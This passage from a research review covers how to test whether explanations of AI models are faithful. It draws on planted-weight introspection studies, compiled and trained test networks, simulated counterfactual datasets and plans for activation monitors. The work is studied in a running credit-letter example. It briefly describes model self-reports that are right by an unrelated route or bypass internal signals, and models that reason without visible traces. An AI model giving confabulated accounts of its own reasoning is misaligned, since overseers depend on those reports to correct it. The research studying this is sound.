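A description can be a useful lead. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of its activity repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The discovery is good evidence about where the behaviour came from, but it doesn't confirm the descriptions' account, in which the model formed a belief about the user.

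*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) makes the output easier to check. Feng's system takes a pattern of activity and writes example texts that should produce it, which a researcher can test by running them through the model. The examples activated 89% of a set of features that Feng had kept out of training. This check establishes what a pattern responds to, but researchers still need to change the pattern to find out whether it affects the model's answer.

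Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out individual concepts from a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that is better at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, partly because it filters out spurious words.

Anthropic researchers now want to monitor models by reading their internal activity. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full account of how networks work and now puts more effort into research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than its predecessors. Reading reasoning traces may therefore reveal less, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve and use monitors that inspect a model's activations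 directly.

A monitor that relied on text descriptions could tolerate some invented details, because a description with the right theme is enough to start an investigation. The details in a credit refusal letter must be accurate. If the letter is right that debt mattered but invents a missed payment in March, the applicant will spend her time disputing a payment that had no effect on the decision.

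## Tests on models whose true causes are known

When an explanation and a test disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Rewriting an input, altering a trace and patching an activation all give estimates of what caused a model's output, and every estimate has errors. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a known cause into a model and checking whether an explanation matches it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used this design to evaluate measures of faithfulness. In one example, they gave one copy of a language model the false information that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy that she is a lawyer. Both copies should deny that she is a singer, but for different reasons, so a good measure should score the explanation "she is a researcher" above "she is a lawyer" for the first copy. They tested seven measures,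 including truncation, inserted mistakes and inserted words, and all of them often did no better than chance.

The design counted ties as failures, which penalises any measure that gives only a yes or a no. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava also planted the facts through the prompt, but a model could deny that Rihanna is a singer without using the planted fact. Other researchers have used more reliable ways to build a known cause into a model.

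### Planted weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats. For every character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, such as floor area or ceiling height. The character prefers the option with the higher score:

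score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight, and each x is an attribute's value on a common scale. Plunkett and colleagues trained both models on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all, and never included the weights in the training data.

They then estimated the weights behind each model's choices from 50 new decisions per character. In separate conversations, where the model could not see those decisions, they asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

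| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind the choices and stated weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with weights stated by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The bottom row shows that common sense can't explain the result, because random weights can't be predicted from general knowledge about flats. The trained models did much better, but a correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones.

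Even a much higher correlation can hide a mistake that matters. Suppose a model has learned one character's weights exactly and states the following:

| Attribute | Assigned weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 80 | 60 |
| Ceiling height | −40 | 10 |
| Natural light | 20 | 20 |
| Quiet | 100 | 70 |
| Walkable area | −60 | −10 |

The assigned weights average 20 and the stated ones 30. To get the correlation, subtract each column's average, multiply the matching entries and add them up, then divide by a term for the spread of each column:

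r = 9,400 ÷ √(20,000 × 4,600) ≈ 0.98

The correlation of 0.98 is almost perfect, yet the model's report gives high ceilings a positive weight when their true weight is negative. If two flats differ only in ceiling height, the model will pick the one with lower ceilings, and anyone who trusted the report would predict the opposite. The correlation also ignores scale, so halving every reported weight would leave it at 0.98.

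### Right for the wrong reason

A correlation also does not show how the model arrived at its report. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have taught the models to state the right weights, as a side effect, without any introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this point about accurate self-reports in general. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too large could often be right, but it would not be monitoring anything in their sense. If a model's report comes from a stored description of itself, an update might change its choices but not the description.

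In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this difference inside the network. They repeated the planted-weights experiment on Qwen3 models of several sizes. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model already chose well (its choices correlated 0.82 with the assigned weights), but its stated weights correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also learned to choose well, but their stated weights correlated negatively with their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues could not explain.

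They then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, one of each pair on the early version and the other on the late version, and estimated which parts of each add-on contributed to choosing and which to reporting. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both the accurate and inaccurate reporters. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The overlap between the two tasks averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means that both tasks use the same parts in the same proportions.

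This is good evidence that accurate reports tend to share causes with the choices they describe. But the two groups overlapped, so we can't tell from the score whether any single model's report shares causes with its choices. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its weights correctly by an unrelated route. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives an example of such a route. Ordinary training to report an internal signal produced reports that bypassed the signal, and the researchers had to intervene on the signal during training to fix this.

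### Networks that run a known algorithm

Planted weights fix a model's preferences, but not the steps by which it applies them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) fixes the steps too, with a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the network first marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention step then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Because these steps are known, any explanation that describes a different mechanism can be identified as wrong.

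Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and every quantity has its own place. A method could therefore succeed on them and fail on less orderly networks. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. They assigned each step of an algorithm to a part of the network, then trained the network with the same kind of swap between runs that Méloux and colleagues used as a test. For example, the output for "aacx" normally ends in 1/4. With the marks from "xacx" inserted, it should end in 1/2, and training penalised the network if it didn't. Training also penalised any change in the output when they swapped values in parts with no assigned step. An earlier method left out this second penalty, and the unassigned parts ended up affecting the output.

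The resulting weights resemble those of ordinary trained networks, but the causes are known with slightly less certainty than in a compiled network. When Gupta and colleagues set parts of the network to zero instead of swapping their values, some parts that should have had no effect changed the output. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider setting parts to zero an unreliable test.

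They used 16 of the networks to score five circuit-finding methods on how well each ranked connections that belong to the algorithm higher than connections that don't. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand, had not established which of the two was better.

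Once the right parts are found, they still have to be explained in words. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models 84 of these circuits, with 163 parts in total. For each part, the language model examined the part's activity, proposed what it did, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal by intervening. The model then assigned the part one of five roles, described it, and described the task of the whole circuit.

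| Language model | Roles correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

Always choosing the most common role would score 44%, so the role scores are less impressive than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually described correctly what a network did, but its descriptions of how the parts did it were much weaker (last two columns). It also had examples of the network's inputs and outputs, from which it could work out the task without understanding the mechanism. A correct summary of a model's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the accompanying causal steps are correct. The stronger models usually based their first guesses on what they had observed. They more often went wrong later, through incomplete test plans, failed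 code or guesses they never confirmed or ruled out.

### True counterfactuals

When testing explanations of models that judge text, it is hard to know how a text would have read if one fact had been different. Gat and colleagues scored their methods on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one concept at a time, such as the food. These rewrites are only guesses at how the original reviews would have read.

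In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoided guesswork by generating texts from a simulated world whose equations they wrote. In their job-application dataset, the equations link facts such as gender, education and work experience, and add random noise. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the resulting facts, a persona and a template, with its own randomness switched off.

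An invented equation shows how this yields a true counterfactual. Suppose

years of experience = 2 × education level + noise

and an applicant has education level 3 and seven years of experience. Her noise term must be 1. If we set her education level to 1 and keep the noise, she has three years of experience. GPT-4o writes her statement again from the new facts, with the same persona and template. Someone who had edited only the education in the original text would have left the seven years in place. The difference between a model's outputs on the two statements is the effect of education on that model.

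Toker and colleagues compared methods of estimating such effects on five models and three datasets. One score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly ranks two changes by their effect. The best method scored 0.74 using *matching*, which means finding an existing text that is similar but differs in the concept. Having a language model rewrite the text scored 0.49, about chance, although rewriting had earlier done better than matching on CEBaB.

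Their explanation is that people and language models edit texts in similar ways, so methods scored higher on CEBaB for resembling a human editor. The result also limits where the order-faithfulness theorem of Gat and colleagues applies, because its assumption about rewritten texts seems to have failed here. The new benchmark could also be biased, in favour of matching, because the matched texts come from the same simulated world as the true counterfactuals. But matching may have the same advantage in practice if the records contain close matches, since a bank's old applications also come from the same world as its new ones.

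When GPT-4o judged the job applications, the three facts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. The best matching method put age in the top three instead of race, and rewriting put socioeconomic status there, so a narrative based on either list would have left out race.

Toker and colleagues point out that the simulated world doesn't need to be realistic for this purpose, because they are measuring what affects the model, not what makes a good employee.

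### When only the label's causes are known

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, used a different kind of known cause. They worked with video frames of people with shoulder pain, where a standard formula computes a pain score from six facial movements, such as lowering the brow and closing the eyes. But a network trained to predict the score may rely on other movements. With ordinary training, their network ranked a pain frame above a pain-free one 83% of the time, yet the movements it relied on hardly overlapped with the six (0.08, where 1 is full overlap). An explanation that listed the six would have misdescribed how the network made its predictions, even though those movements determine the score.

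They then trained the network to respond to the six movements and ignore the others. The overlap rose to 0.57, and accuracy at ranking frames fell slightly, to 79%. A further experiment on emotions shows that such agreement proves little about the world. A network trained on a scrambled list of causes matched the scrambled list (0.71) more closely than the original (0.44).

Huynh and colleagues also tested written explanations. When they switched off a movement inside the network, freely written explanations stopped mentioning it only 6% of the time. The rate rose to 62% when they made the text generator suppress the names of inactive movements.

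### Do the results carry over to ordinary models?

Gupta and colleagues make the best argument that results on these test networks carry over to large language models. Their networks are small and each runs one algorithm, so a method that can't find the circuit in one of them is unlikely to find one in a large language model. A failure is therefore more informative than a success. But a method can also fail because of how the researchers built the network. Their training left very small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly.

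Two studies also provide some direct evidence from circuits and preferences that nobody had planted. Khan and colleagues tried their approach on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of its ten parts correctly. However, researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, and Claude may have reproduced it from its training data. Plunkett and colleagues found that after training on correct reports, GPT-4o also became better at stating its unplanted preferences, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. Those preferences weren't random, though, so a model could state many of them correctly from common sense.

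The main objection to these tests is that a short training run leaves unusually obvious traces in a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted traits, built on seven language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers compared each model's internal activity before and after training, using only the first few tokens of unrelated web text. When they amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a recipe. An AI investigator that could see these differences was more than 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the model.

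A method that finds a planted cause may therefore be detecting traces of the training that planted it. A cause acquired over months of varied training might not have such traces. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of them, though it sometimes made the trait harder to plant. The study did not include models with planted weights, so it does not refute those experiments, but it is a reason to repeat them with mixed data.

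Planted causes are also simpler than ordinary ones. Plunkett and colleagues used five attributes whose effects add up. No single weight can describe a model that raises the risk only when the loan is large and the applicant is under 25. They also listed the five attributes and asked the model for a number for each. To explain an ordinary decision, a model has to pick out the causes from everything in the application. A model that could state the weight of religion when asked might never mention religion in an ordinary explanation.

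There is less sign that models have special knowledge of their more ordinary behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to everyday prompts would affect their own answers. But neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did after training on the same data.

A bank could make the comparison closer by planting a rule in a copy of its own system. It could relabel old applications according to a chosen rule that includes an interaction or two, then train a credit model and generate letters as it usually does. If the letters misstate a rule that the model demonstrably follows, the bank has strong reason to distrust the letters it sends to real applicants. If they state the rule correctly, the bank still has to test the real letters, because its real model may have learned something the planted rule didn't cover.
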